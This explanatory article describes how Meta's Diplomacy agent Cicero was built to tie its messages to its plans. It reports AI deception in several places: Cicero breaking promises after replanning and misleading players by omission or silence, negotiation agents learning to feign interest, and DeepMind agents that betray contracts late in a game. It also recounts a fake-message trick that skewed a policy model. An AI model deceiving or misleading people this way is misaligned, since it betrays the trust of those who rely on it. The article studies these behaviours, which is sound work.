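# How Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, was designed to be honest

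## Why honesty might help in a game known for betrayal

Cicero is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which the players negotiate in private before every move. Researchers at Meta built it and presented it in *Science* in 2022. Between 19 August and 13 October of that year, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, and the researchers told them only afterwards that one of their opponents had been a program. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its human opponents.

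Earlier game-playing programs had mastered chess, Go and poker, where talking to the opponent has no value. In Diplomacy, talk matters a great deal, and a fair amount of it is false. The Cicero team nevertheless designed an agent whose messages were meant to match its plans, and described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke with. They expected this to help the agent win games as well as look good, for reasons that depend on the rules of Diplomacy.

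### How Diplomacy works

Seven players play Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of Europe, starting in 1901. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centers (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). A player who holds 18 supply centers wins outright. Players command armies and fleets, with at most one unit in a region, and supply centers determine how many units each player may keep. In the spring and fall of each game year, every player writes an order for each unit to hold, move to a neighboring region, support another unit or, for a fleet, convoy an army across water. All the orders are revealed at the same time.

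Support makes the game social. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker usually fails. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives a simple example in which a Red unit in Burgundy and a Blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in. If a second Red unit, in Picardy, supports the one in Burgundy, Red takes Paris. The supporting unit may also belong to another player. If a third player owned the unit in Picardy, Red would need to persuade that player to help, and Blue would be trying to do the same.

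Before each round of orders, players talk privately, one-to-one. In Cicero's league, they had five minutes per round for these talks. Players can discuss anything, but their agreements aren't binding. A player can promise the same support to both Red and Blue, then order the unit elsewhere, and neither will find out until the orders are revealed. Diplomacy players call it a "stab" when someone attacks a player who was led to expect cooperation.

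Outright wins are rare. The league stopped each game at the end of 1908. If nobody had won by then, it divided the score in proportion to the square of each player's supply centers, so ten centers scored four times as much as five. Taking centers from an ally near the end can therefore raise a player's score considerably.

### The team and the agent

The paper has 26 authors, most of them at Meta and some also at universities. Noam Brown, Emily Dinan, Adam Lerer and Mike Lewis were the corresponding authors. Another author, Andrew Goff, had won the Diplomacy world championship three times, according to Meta. Cicero has three main parts. A planning module predicts what the other players will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's own orders. A dialogue model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, writes messages based on an intent from the planning module, meaning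 a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. Filters then discard messages that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or seem likely to hurt Cicero's position. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

### The case for telling the truth

The team's argument starts from the need for support. The seven players are roughly equal in strength, so a player who fights alone mostly ends up in standoffs, and Meta tells newcomers that the only way to win is to work with others. But a unit that supports another player cannot also be used for defense that turn, so allies are unlikely to offer support to someone whose promises they don't trust. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore consider winning trust necessary for success, even though the game encourages players to trust nobody.

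In a Reddit question session in December 2022, Cicero's team, writing as MetaAI_Official, granted that many players lie but said that the best ones do so very infrequently because it destroys the trust they have built. Honesty also helps allies coordinate. A player who orders a unit to support an attack must name the move it is supporting, and the support is wasted if the ally moves elsewhere. Two players can avoid this by telling each other their real orders.

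The habits of strong players are limited evidence that honesty helps, because honesty may have made them strong or they may already have been skilled enough to do well without lying. Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* suggests the second explanation, saying that lies help casual players because they lack the tactical mastery to plan far ahead. The difference may not matter much for Cicero, since its planning module was good at tactics and it could presumably do well without lying too.

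Goff went further and said that honesty improved Cicero's results. Goff told Vice that as Cicero became more truthful, it more often revealed its tactics, or simply its plan to attack, to the player it was about to attack. "Performance was better even if CICERO just straight out said it was attacking", Goff said. One reason Goff gave was that a player who hears the truth about an attack has grounds to believe Cicero later, when it promises not to attack. The other was that the leaked tactics do little damage, because the victim cannot tell whether they are true, a bluff or a double bluff.

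The second explanation fits awkwardly with the first. If victims give no weight to what an attacker tells them, the attacker loses nothing by telling the truth, but benefits only afterwards, when the orders are public and the victim can check. The argument therefore holds only if opponents remember who told them the truth and enough of the game is left for that to matter.

Goff also said that Cicero "learnt" that lies are a poor strategy, as the best human players do. This is best read as a description of what the team learned. The dialogue model was trained to imitate human messages, including many lies, and the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that taught Cicero to value board positions involved no dialogue. Training never rewarded or penalized a message for its effect on the outcome of a game. The team deliberately designed Cicero to be honest after watching how different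 versions played. Goff was not a neutral observer of those versions, because he had long regarded the stab as a poor option and a kind of personal failure.

Lerer gave a rather different account, writing that Cicero could not judge how much a particular lie would damage its chances of cooperating with the same player later. According to Lerer, this was one reason Cicero did not use deception effectively, and it was why the team abandoned deception. That explanation is specific to Cicero's limits and leaves open whether an agent with better judgment would benefit from lying occasionally.

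Bakhtin and colleagues confirm the limitation Lerer described. They write that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how its words might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. If such an agent were free to lie, it would weigh what it could gain this turn but not what it would lose in later turns, so it would lie far too often. A general rule of honesty is a crude substitute for the missing calculation, but probably better than none.

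Lewis had already seen negotiating agents learn to deceive in pursuit of reward. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to divide books, hats and balls with a partner whose valuations they could not see. Some of the agents learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it. Nobody had designed this behaviour, and the people whose dialogues supplied the training data had generally been honest. But each negotiation stood alone, so deceiving a partner had no consequences in later ones.

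### What the team published as evidence

The claim that deception had been tried and had failed also reached the press. The original article, Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, reports that early versions of the agent were more outright deceptive and did quite poorly, and that the agent did much better after the researchers added filters to make it lie less. This passage is the reporter's paraphrase, and it doesn't include scores or describe what the early versions did or whom they played. Brown, whom the article quotes directly, said that the team was "filtering out the most extreme forms of deception, because that's not helpful", and added that Cicero would still leave things out for strategic reasons. Lerer's word "abandoned" is consistent with this account. Three recollections from inside the project therefore support the claim, but none comes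 with numbers.

Neither the paper nor its supplement compares an honest Cicero with a lying one. The closest comparison is a set of simulated games in which Brown and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another, with 280 games for each pairing. An equal share of the score among the seven players would be 14.3%.

| Version of Cicero | Against six agents imitating human play | Against six copies of Cicero |
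|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |

The games against imitation agents are no evidence either way on whether honesty helps. Cicero scored no better, and may have scored a few points worse, when its messages were tied to its plans, but the team warned against taking this as a measure of honesty's value. The imitation agents had learned from human games that friendly players send each other many messages, so they responded to any flood of friendly messages by being friendly. Without filters, more messages got through, and the score rose almost regardless of their content. The stripped-down version also wasn't designed to deceive. Its dialogue model wrote what a person might plausibly have written in that position, without access to Cicero's plans, so its promises were true or false by accident, whereas a deceptive agent would choose its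 falsehoods to gain something by them.

All of this also assumes that Cicero won because of what it said. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later examined Cicero's communication and strategy with that assumption in mind.

### A reputation that lasts one game

People who play Diplomacy in clubs and tournaments meet again, so a reputation for lying hurts them in later games. For a champion, this may be the main reason to be truthful. But players in Cicero's league could not see each other's usernames during a game, so any trust Cicero earned or lost disappeared when the game ended, about two hours after it began.

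Cicero still had a reputation to protect within a game. A game of eight game years, with a spring and a fall in each, has sixteen rounds of negotiation, so a player whom Cicero deceived in 1902 had plenty of time to retaliate. By the fall of 1908, the last round, no time was left. If trust were the only reason for honesty, an agent should be truthful early and become less so as the final year approaches. Cicero's honesty rule applied equally throughout the game, which the trust argument does not explain.

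One of Cicero's developers responded to criticism of a demonstration video in which a person who knew the other six players were all Cicero won by exploiting the way it played. The developer replied that the team had built the agent for games in which nobody knows which players are programs, or whether any are. In such games, people reasonably assume that any opponent may hit back if attacked, so Cicero benefits from a reputation for tit-for-tat (answering each betrayal in kind) without having to demonstrate it. The planning module relied on the assumption that the others saw Cicero as one of a range of possible players, some close to ordinary human habits and some bent on maximizing their score, while Cicero itself played close to the maximizing end. The developer added that if opponents had known they were playing Cicero, the team would have changed that assumption, and Cicero would have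 played a more mixed and less exploitable game.

Anonymity gives every player the same reputation, so opponents may expect Cicero to take revenge if they betray it. This is a good answer to the worry that people would exploit Cicero, but it does not help much as a defense of honesty. Players can just as easily expect a liar to keep promises, at least until the first lie comes out.

### When breaking promises pays

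Whether honesty helps a player thus seems to depend on how the others respond to lies. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this directly in Diplomacy. Their agents do not converse but make formal contracts about the coming turn, either a promise of peace or an exact list of moves for both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not.

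The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. One type, the Conditional Deviator, assumes that its partner will keep the agreement and picks the most profitable move in response, even if the contract forbids it. It won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their word. Honesty is therefore a disadvantage among players who never react to a broken promise.

Two kinds of defense changed this. Some agents stopped dealing with anyone who had broken a contract with them, which reduced the advantage of cheating and in some line-ups removed it. Others, the Sanctioning Agents, retaliated for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximized *V*<sub>own</sub> − α*V*<sub>deviator</sub>, where each *V* is an estimate of that player's chance of winning and α, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on harming the deviator. When most of the players were Sanctioning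 Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than the agents they cheated.

An agent that chose carefully when to cheat could still gain a small advantage. The researchers tuned a "Learned Deviator" against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept every contract until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players' power to retaliate was small enough, and after that it behaved like a Conditional Deviator. The version that won most often honored at least 99.7% of its contracts. When it did break a peace contract, it first did so around turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with contracts that listed exact moves. Kramár and colleagues remark that people play Diplomacy similarly, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end.

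These results partly support the Cicero team's argument. Against opponents who punish, the best policy was to be honest almost all the time, though never completely, and the people in Cicero's league could certainly punish by withholding support or attacking. But sanctioning also hurts the agent that does it, and the researchers found that a population of sanctioners was only close to stable, since its members had some incentive to stop punishing or to begin cheating themselves. Contracts that cover a single turn are also much clearer than promises made in conversation, where people can often dispute whether a promise was broken.

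The most useful finding for Cicero is probably that the late cheat's advantage is small. To gain it, an agent has to recognize the one moment when a betrayal will go unpunished, which means estimating how its victims could still retaliate. Lerer complained that Cicero could not make that kind of estimate about its lies. If the figures carry over to games with people, which nobody has shown, a flat rule against lying reduced Cicero's wins by a percent or two and prevented the much larger losses of an agent that lies at the wrong time.

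## Tying messages to planned moves

Cicero's dialogue model learned to write by imitating people, which makes a rule against lying hard to apply. It trained on nearly 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net, learning to predict what a player would write next. Without other controls, it would lie in much the same situations as those players did.

The team's remedy was to give the model Cicero's real plan during play, in the form of an "intent". This only works if the model has learned from examples in which the messages match the orders. WebDiplomacy's records contain the messages and the final orders, but not what each player was planning when writing each message, so the team had to fill in those plans for every message.

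Bakhtin and colleagues labelled each training message with its intent, which they defined as the orders that sender and recipient would most likely give, in the current turn and the next few, if nobody wrote anything more. The label had to reflect what the message conveyed, whatever the sender did afterwards. They therefore rejected the obvious alternative, the orders the two players gave at the end of the turn, because the sender may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message. Lies would do the most damage. Suppose England promises to support France and then attacks. If the final orders were the label, the model would be trained on a friendly promise paired with an attack on France, and would learn to write friendly promises whenever the plan is to attack. Given Cicero's true plan to attack, it would then write lies.

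### Finding the likely lies

To produce these labels, the team trained an intent model, which predicts players' orders from the board and the conversation. Training it required examples of people doing what they had said they would do. Nobody had marked the lies in the data, so the team relied on people's tendency to complain when they catch someone lying.

They took a dialogue model trained without intents and used it to estimate how likely an accusation was at the start of the next turn. Brown and colleagues give "you lied to me last turn" as an example. For each pair of players, they added up the probabilities of a set of such messages, and the largest of these sums became the turn's lie score:

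*L*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *D*<sub>t</sub>) = max<sub>i,j</sub> Σ<sub>m∈M</sub> *P*<sub>i→j</sub>(*m* | *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, *D*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *D*<sub>t</sub> is the dialogue of turn *t*, *s*<sub>t+1</sub> is the state of the game after everyone has seen the orders, *M* is the set of accusing messages, and *P*<sub>i→j</sub> is the probability that player *i* sends message *m* to player *j*. The score takes the maximum, so one probable accusation is enough to give the whole turn a high score, even if nobody made that accusation in the real game.

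The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, which they called the truthful subset. The score probably misses lies that the victim would not notice, and it also flags honest players whose plans changed, since their allies would complain too. Removing those turns does little harm, because a turn in which someone's orders no longer match their messages is a bad example for the intent model even if the player was honest.

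The developers trained only the intent model on the truthful subset alone, and Cicero did not use that model during play. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which accuses Cicero of betraying players, is therefore wrong to say that they trained Cicero on this subset. The dialogue model also learned from the liars' messages, but with new labels. If England falsely promised to support France, the label should show England giving that support, so that the model learns from the message how to offer support when it is planned.

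### Labeling the messages

For each message, the intent model used the conversation only up to that point, so later changes of plan could not affect the label. The team then appended two invented messages, in which each player tells the other, "I've entered those orders." Many Diplomacy messages are questions or proposals, and without this addition the model would have had to predict whether the other player would accept. It predicted the sender's orders from all of the sender's conversations, but the recipient's orders only from the conversation between the two, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

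Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a conversation between England, which has a fleet in the North Sea, and France, which has a unit in Belgium. England asks whether France would like the fleet to support Belgium. France declines because the unit in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. If the team had used the final orders as labels, England's opening question would have been labeled with an attack on Holland that nobody had yet mentioned. The intent model receives only the question and the invented agreement, so it labels the question with the fleet supporting Belgium and the French unit staying there. England's last message is labeled with the French unit moving to Holland with English support. Given the board, the conversation and those orders, the dialogue model learns to write "Alright, I'll support you in."

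During play, the planning module supplies the orders instead. In a second conversation, England suggests a "bounce" in the English Channel, where both players move there so that neither gets in. France refuses because it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. The planning module then has England move from London to the North Sea and France from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic, and the dialogue model writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

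To check the labels, the team matched 194 messages by hand to the orders they referred to and counted how often the intent model's prediction included those orders. Each row of this table adds one step to the row above.

| Intent model | Predictions that include the hand-labeled orders |
|---|---|
| Base model | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on dialogue | 87% |
| With the invented agreement | 93% |
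| Trained only on the truthful subset | 97% |

Using the truthful subset added only the last four points of the final 97% match, or about eight of the 194 messages. Most of the improvement came from the invented agreement and from a model that was better at interpreting Diplomacy conversations. Removing suspected lies helped much less than its prominence in later accounts of Cicero suggests.

### Choosing an intent during play

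Cicero chooses its own half of the intent differently from the recipient's half. Its own half is the one set of orders it currently plans to play. According to Brown and colleagues, the planning module outputs only one set so that Cicero's words and behavior stay consistent. In the MetaAI_Official question session, Noam Brown wrote that Cicero "always inputs the action it actually intends to take."

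Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this has drawbacks. A truthful message can reveal to a player which of their territories Cicero is about to attack, a risk the team tried to reduce with filters. The dialogue model also had few training examples of messages tied to hostile plans, because people planning an attack seldom announce it to the victim.

For the recipient, Cicero looks for plausible orders that suit its own interests. A set of orders counts as plausible if its probability is at least a tenth of that of the most likely set. If the most likely set has a probability of 40%, for example, any set below 4% is excluded. A set must pass this test under both the planning module's prediction of what the recipient will do and a model of what people tend to propose at that point in a conversation. From the sets that pass both, Cicero picks the one with the highest expected value for itself,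 assuming that it carries out its own plan. If no set passes both, it uses the orders a person would most likely propose.

So Cicero is honest about its own moves, but self-interested in the moves it proposes to others. The planning module gives high probability to moves that benefit the recipient, which should keep Cicero from asking for anything absurd. But when the recipient has several plausible moves, Cicero argues for the one it prefers, even if another would be better for the recipient. Human allies do this too, and it isn't lying, but calling it "helpful" is an overstatement.

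The intent also covers the next round of moves, but this part is tied much less closely to Cicero's plans. To save time, the team did not have the planning module work out future orders, and instead used an imitation model to fill in what a person would probably have in mind. Cicero could therefore offer support next season in return for help now, and the message would fully match its intent even though Cicero had never calculated whether it would want to give that support.

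### How well the messages fit the plan

The intents changed what Cicero wrote. In one position, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the dialogue model different plans for England and compared the messages it wrote to France. When England planned to take Belgium with French help, the model wrote, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When England planned to help France take Belgium, the model offered support.

To measure the effect, two expert players judged messages written for 126 game situations by three versions of the model. A plain language model, which saw only the conversation, wrote messages consistent with the plan in 76.19% of cases. Adding the state of the game raised this to 83.33%, and adding intents raised it to 92.86%. The number of messages that did not fit the plan fell from 30 to 21 and then to 9. The plain model's score is high for a model that did not have access to the plan, probably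 because many Diplomacy messages commit the sender to very little. The drop from 21 misfits to 9 is therefore more informative than the percentages. The experts also rated 37.30% of the messages with intents as notably high quality, against 20.64% for the plain model.

Both experts co-authored the paper. They knew a model had written every message, but not which model, so they could not easily have favored Cicero's version. However, they had picked the 126 situations from human games because they found them interesting. The messages had not yet gone through Cicero's filters.

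The team never tried the weaker versions against human players. Emily Dinan explained in the MetaAI_Official session that a model without intents would probably have frustrated its opponents, making them unlikely to cooperate and quick to recognize it as an AI. The expert ratings are therefore the most direct published evidence that intents made Cicero's messages more truthful. However, those ratings apply only to the time a message is written, and Cicero gives its orders later.

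### When the plan changes

Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, so its final orders may differ from the plan behind an earlier message. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes the agent's conversations as grounded in plans that it "develops and revises over time."

Without this revision, Cicero could not respond to what people told it. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero is playing France, is fighting England, and proposes a truce. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for Cicero's fleet withdrawing to the North Atlantic, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat and withdraws its fleet as agreed. If England replies that it cannot trust Cicero, Cicero plans to attack Edinburgh. If England instead asks it to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero still withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because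 moving them would leave it too exposed.

Talking led to more cooperation on the board. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave in its league games with the ones it would have given before anyone had spoken. They counted moves in which one player supported another and the supported player made the move. Cicero gave or received 2.6 of these supports per game after the conversations, compared with about 2.1 before. The human players averaged 3.5.

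The same process can lead Cicero to abandon a promise. It may promise England a move, then adopt a better plan after hearing from Germany. England will not learn of the change unless Cicero happens to write again. The model that decides whether to message a given player takes the conversation and the board as input, but not Cicero's intents, so a change of plan cannot by itself prompt a correction.

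*More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes such a case. Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, but then moves to Denmark to defend against France and doesn't tell England. The researchers count this as a broken commitment, and even as deception, because England may have acted on the agreement. Goff described Cicero's own lapses more kindly in the MetaAI_Official session, writing that it only "lied" by accident, when it meant a message and then changed its plan. Both descriptions can fit the same event. Either way, England has wasted its support, but Germany's motives might affect whether England should trust it again.

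The league's fast pace further weakened the link between Cicero's messages and its planned moves. Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, which is slow for a five-minute turn. The team therefore used a separate machine for the conversation with each player and another to update the orders, and all of them ran independently. The machine writing to England did not restart when Germany sent a message, so it could finish and send a message based on a plan that Cicero had just dropped. Cicero also reused an intent for several messages in a row if it had received nothing new. Brown and colleagues call the resulting messages "slightly stale" with respect to the other conversations.

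### How much a promise counts in the final choice

Once Cicero has promised something, the promise becomes part of the conversation, and the conversation does have some influence on the final orders. It first helps to narrow the options. The planning module considers 35 sets of orders per player, mostly chosen for being likely given the conversation. Cicero then picks the set *a* with the highest value of

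*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected score if it plays *a* against its predictions for the other players. The term τ(*a*) is the probability of *a* under the dialogue-conditional policy, a prediction learned from human games of what a player would do given the board and the conversation. The weight λ is 0.003. If Cicero has promised to support England, orders that include the support will usually have a higher τ than orders that don't, so the second part of the formula favors keeping the promise.

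Cicero only slightly favors orders that are more likely given the conversation. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an equal share among seven players is about 0.143. If one set of orders is ten times less likely than another given the conversation, it gets an extra penalty of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero will choose it anyway if its expected score is higher by more than that. Orders that are a hundred times less likely need an expected score only about 0.014 higher.

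Suppose Cicero were playing Germany in the example above, with these invented numbers. After the conversation, moving to Sweden has a probability of 50% and an expected score of 0.200, and moving to Denmark has a probability of 5% and an expected score of 0.210. The formula gives Sweden about 0.198 and Denmark about 0.201, so Cicero goes to Denmark. If Denmark's expected score were only 0.205, Cicero would keep its word and go to Sweden.

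A difference of 0.007 is also small in game terms. If five players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 supply centers, the league's scoring gives a player with five centers 0.100. Taking one more center from the player with eight would have raised that score to 0.146. A move that raises the chance of gaining that center by 15 percentage points therefore adds about 0.007 to the expected score, enough to outweigh a promise that made the alternative ten times more likely.

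Cicero modeled other players as more consistent than itself. When predicting their moves, it used six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3. At 0.3, a player would need to gain 0.69, more than two thirds of the whole score, before choosing orders ten times less likely than the alternative. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that they used a small λ for Cicero's own choice to give it more leeway when the most human-like move was a poor one. On the first turn, however, they multiplied the λ values by ten so that Cicero's openings would be as varied as people's. Brown and colleagues say that the small λ still made Cicero prefer orders consistent with the dialogue when several options had similar values.

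The expected score doesn't make up for this weakness, because the model that estimates it isn't given any of the dialogue. An attack that breaks a promise gets the same score as the same attack with no promise behind it. Old promises eventually stop having any effect, since the models that do receive the conversation typically get only the last few turns of it, according to Dinan.

A larger λ would have made Cicero more likely to keep its word, but also easy to manipulate. The dialogue-conditional policy learned which orders tend to follow which conversations, and it does not distinguish what Cicero promised from what someone else claims it promised. Brown and colleagues tested a policy of this kind in a position where England was about 94% likely to convoy an army to Norway. They then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed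 to this, but the model gave the move to Belgium a probability of 85%. People rarely write such thanks without a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

To bind Cicero to its promises without exposing it to this trick, the team would have needed a record of what Cicero had said and a penalty for going back on it, but the design had neither. It made Cicero's messages match the plan it held within a few seconds of writing them, and did little to make Cicero keep to that plan when it found a better one.

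## Filtering messages, and what Cicero left unsaid

Even when given Cicero's true plan, the dialogue model sometimes wrote messages that strayed from it, contradicted earlier messages or described moves that nobody had made. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, and Brown and colleagues worried that a nonsensical one could make an ally stop trusting Cicero. Bad messages also tended to lead to more bad messages, because the model imitated its own earlier ones. The team therefore had Cicero run each message through several filters before sending it.

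### The nonsense filter

The nonsense filter consists of 16 classifiers, each trained to tell real human messages from automatically corrupted ones. The simplest corruption swaps one name for another, so that "Move to Paris this turn" becomes "Move to Picardy this turn." For other examples, the team blanked out half the words in a message and had a language model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. The result usually read well but got details wrong. The team also made extra examples of mistakes the dialogue model was prone to, such as miscounting units, confusing "can" with "can't" and giving bad reasons after the word "because." To train a classifier to spot replies that don't follow from the conversation, they kept the reply and deleted one to three of the messages before it.

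Each classifier estimates the probability that a draft is nonsense, and the filter rejects the draft if any estimate exceeds that classifier's threshold. The team set the thresholds using 1,448 messages from games Cicero had played during development. Experts had labeled 348 of these messages as nonsense. At the chosen thresholds, the filter caught 90.2% of the nonsense but rejected 63.19% of all the messages, including about 55% of the sensible ones. On a separate set of 362 messages, 96 of them nonsense, Bakhtin and colleagues report that the filter caught 83% of the nonsense, so about 16 nonsensical messages got through. In tournament games, it rejected 53% of drafts.

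Rejecting so many good drafts takes extra time but does little other harm, unless the filter favors a particular kind of message. Cicero's filter mostly didn't limit it to short, bland messages like "ok", which a strict filter might favor because they are unlikely to contain a mistake. The filter reduced the median length of messages by 7.3%, and by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

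This training did not mark lies written by people as wrong, because they were still real human messages. But 12 of the 16 classifiers also received the intent. In their training examples, the real message usually fit the intent, while a corrupted version with "will" in place of "won't" often did not. So these classifiers probably caught some drafts that contradicted Cicero's plan, although the team did not measure how many.

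Some contradictions still got through the filters. In one test game, Cicero was playing Austria and asked Italy to move a unit from Apulia to Venice. Italy agreed. Cicero then wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there instead. Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" A player unaware of Cicero's failings could easily have taken this for double-dealing.

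Several members of the team later tried a different way to find such mistakes. *AutoReply* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a dialogue model can detect errors in its own drafts by estimating how likely the other player is to reply with something like "I don't understand." The team had used much the same method to find suspected lies in the training data.

Cicero also had to be kept from making false statements unrelated to the current game. People on webDiplomacy chat about their lives, earlier games and problems with the website, and the dialogue model learned to do the same, although it had no life to describe and no information about earlier games or the website. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases that had come up in such messages, including "timezone," "previous game" and "internet." In a sample of 1,330 drafts from Cicero's first 15 official games, the list blocked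 ten. It could only block inventions that someone had anticipated, and it did not stop Cicero from telling a player about a girlfriend, an example that Park and colleagues made well known.

### The intent-correspondence filter

The second filter checks a draft against the orders Cicero currently plans to give. A model that predicts orders from the board and the conversation estimates the probability of those orders with and without the draft added to the conversation. If adding it lowers the probability by more than half a percentage point, Cicero rejects the draft.

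Suppose Cicero is playing England and plans to move a fleet into the English Channel, and the model gives those orders a probability of 30% (the numbers here are invented). If a draft message promises France that England will stay out of the Channel, the probability might drop to 5%, and Cicero would reject the draft. A draft about Russia's plans in Sweden would leave the probability close to 30% and would pass.

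If the filter subtracts one probability from the other, as Brown and colleagues' description suggests, it can't reject any message when the planned orders start with a probability below 0.005, because no message can lower the probability by that much. Even a flat denial of the plan would pass. Surprise attacks are the plans most likely to have such low probabilities, and false messages about them do the most harm.

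The team set the threshold using 1,013 messages that an early version of Cicero had sent in five games against people. Experts found 20 that did not match the intent. The filter caught 65% of these, or about 13. It also rejected 24% of the other 993 messages, or about 238, so only about one in 19 rejected messages was a real mismatch. Filtering reduced the share of mismatches from 2% to about 0.9%, which would be roughly one per game at Cicero's rate of writing. The filter may have done somewhat worse on new messages, because the team chose the threshold on these same ones, and the 65% is a rough figure because it is based on only 20 mismatches.

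In live games the filter rejected 18.78% of drafts. Most of these were probably harmless, but losing them may not have mattered much. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself found that most of the rejected messages were not clear mismatches, and described the bad ones as poor dialogue or "generic waffle." The expert found no case of the filter blocking a mismatch that would have helped Cicero. This is slight evidence for the team's view that honesty put the agent at little disadvantage, since a useful lie would have shown up as such a mismatch.

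The filter tests a message only against Cicero's own orders for the current turn. Suppose Cicero has promised to support England and then decides to attack it. If the next draft repeats the promise, the filter should reject it, because the promise makes the attack look less likely. But a draft that openly breaks the promise passes. The filter also doesn't test promises about later turns or claims about other players. If Cicero told France that Italy was planning an attack, the filter couldn't check whether Italy had said so.

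### The value filter

Honesty about its plans was a problem for Cicero when it planned to attack the player it was writing to. In the Stanford lecture *Strategic Games*, Noam Brown recalled a message from early testing in which Cicero, playing England, announced its hostile intentions to France and added, "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant." Brown said that in such cases the team wanted Cicero to send nothing or something much blander, which need not be "an outright lie." Brown and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where a player about to play rock should not say so. They conclude that good communication in Diplomacy requires "discretion" about what to reveal.

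For the value filter, the dialogue model writes eight drafts, and the planning module predicts what the recipient would do after reading each one. It then calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero carries out its plan against that response. A draft that gives away an attack on Paris would lead France to defend Paris, so it gets a low score. The prediction takes the recipient's interests into account, so asking for a move that is obviously bad for the recipient raises a draft's score very little.

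Cicero uses these scores only when the choice of message seems to matter, which means the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score or by a factor of at least 1.1. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it applies, Cicero drops the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks one of the other five at random.

This rule is mild. If five of the eight drafts reveal the attack and they have the lowest scores, two of them remain, and Cicero has a 40% chance of sending one. The team wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much. The mild rule probably also made Cicero less manipulative. If it had always sent the highest-scoring draft, it would have favored whatever wording did most to push the other player toward moves that suited Cicero.

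The score doesn't measure whether a message is true. A false promise to leave Paris alone would keep France off its guard, so the value filter would rank it above an honest warning. Cicero relied on its truthful intents and the intent-correspondence filter to keep such promises out of its messages. The score also doesn't include what France will think of Cicero afterwards. According to Brown's lecture, adding dialogue to the model that values positions would have required far more data and made everything much more expensive.

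In 127 situations, Diplomacy experts compared a message the filter had kept with one it had rejected. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time. That is better than chance, but it measures which messages experts preferred, not whether the filter helped Cicero win supply centers. If leaked attack plans do as little harm as Goff believed, the filter protected Cicero from only a small loss.

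### Misleading without a false statement

Even if everything Cicero wrote had been true, it could have misled people by leaving things out, most simply by not writing to them at all. A separate model, the message scheduler, predicted whether a person in Cicero's position would send another message to a given player. It had learned this from human games and did not receive Cicero's intents. If people tend to go quiet before an attack, the scheduler would have learned that pattern.

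With the scheduler alone, Cicero would have sent too few messages. The top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the team added two rules. In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. Throughout the game, it also tried to write to any player with whom its initial plan involved cooperation, such as supporting each other's units or attacking a common opponent. No similar rule applied to players it planned to attack, so after the first two years an intended victim might hear from Cicero only if the scheduler predicted a message or the victim wrote first. Cicero usually replied to messages, staying silent only when the scheduler put the chance of no further message at 75% or more. This reply rule matched human judgment in 92% of 59 test cases.

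When Cicero did write, it could leave out part of its plan. An intent lists orders for all of Cicero's units, but a message rarely mentions them all, and the dialogue model had learned from people which ones to bring up. An example that Bakhtin and colleagues use to show how intents shape messages also shows this kind of omission. England plans to land an army in Norway and to move aggressively against Russia in the Barents Sea. The model's message to Germany mentions both moves. Its message to Russia mentions only the first: "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" The model sends Russia the same message when England's plan doesn't include the Barents Sea. The question is truthful under either plan, but Russia can't tell from it whether England will attack.

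The value filter could add to this effect by dropping a draft that mentioned the attack. It always left five drafts, so it could not stop Cicero from sending a message, but it made Cicero more likely to send a vaguer one.

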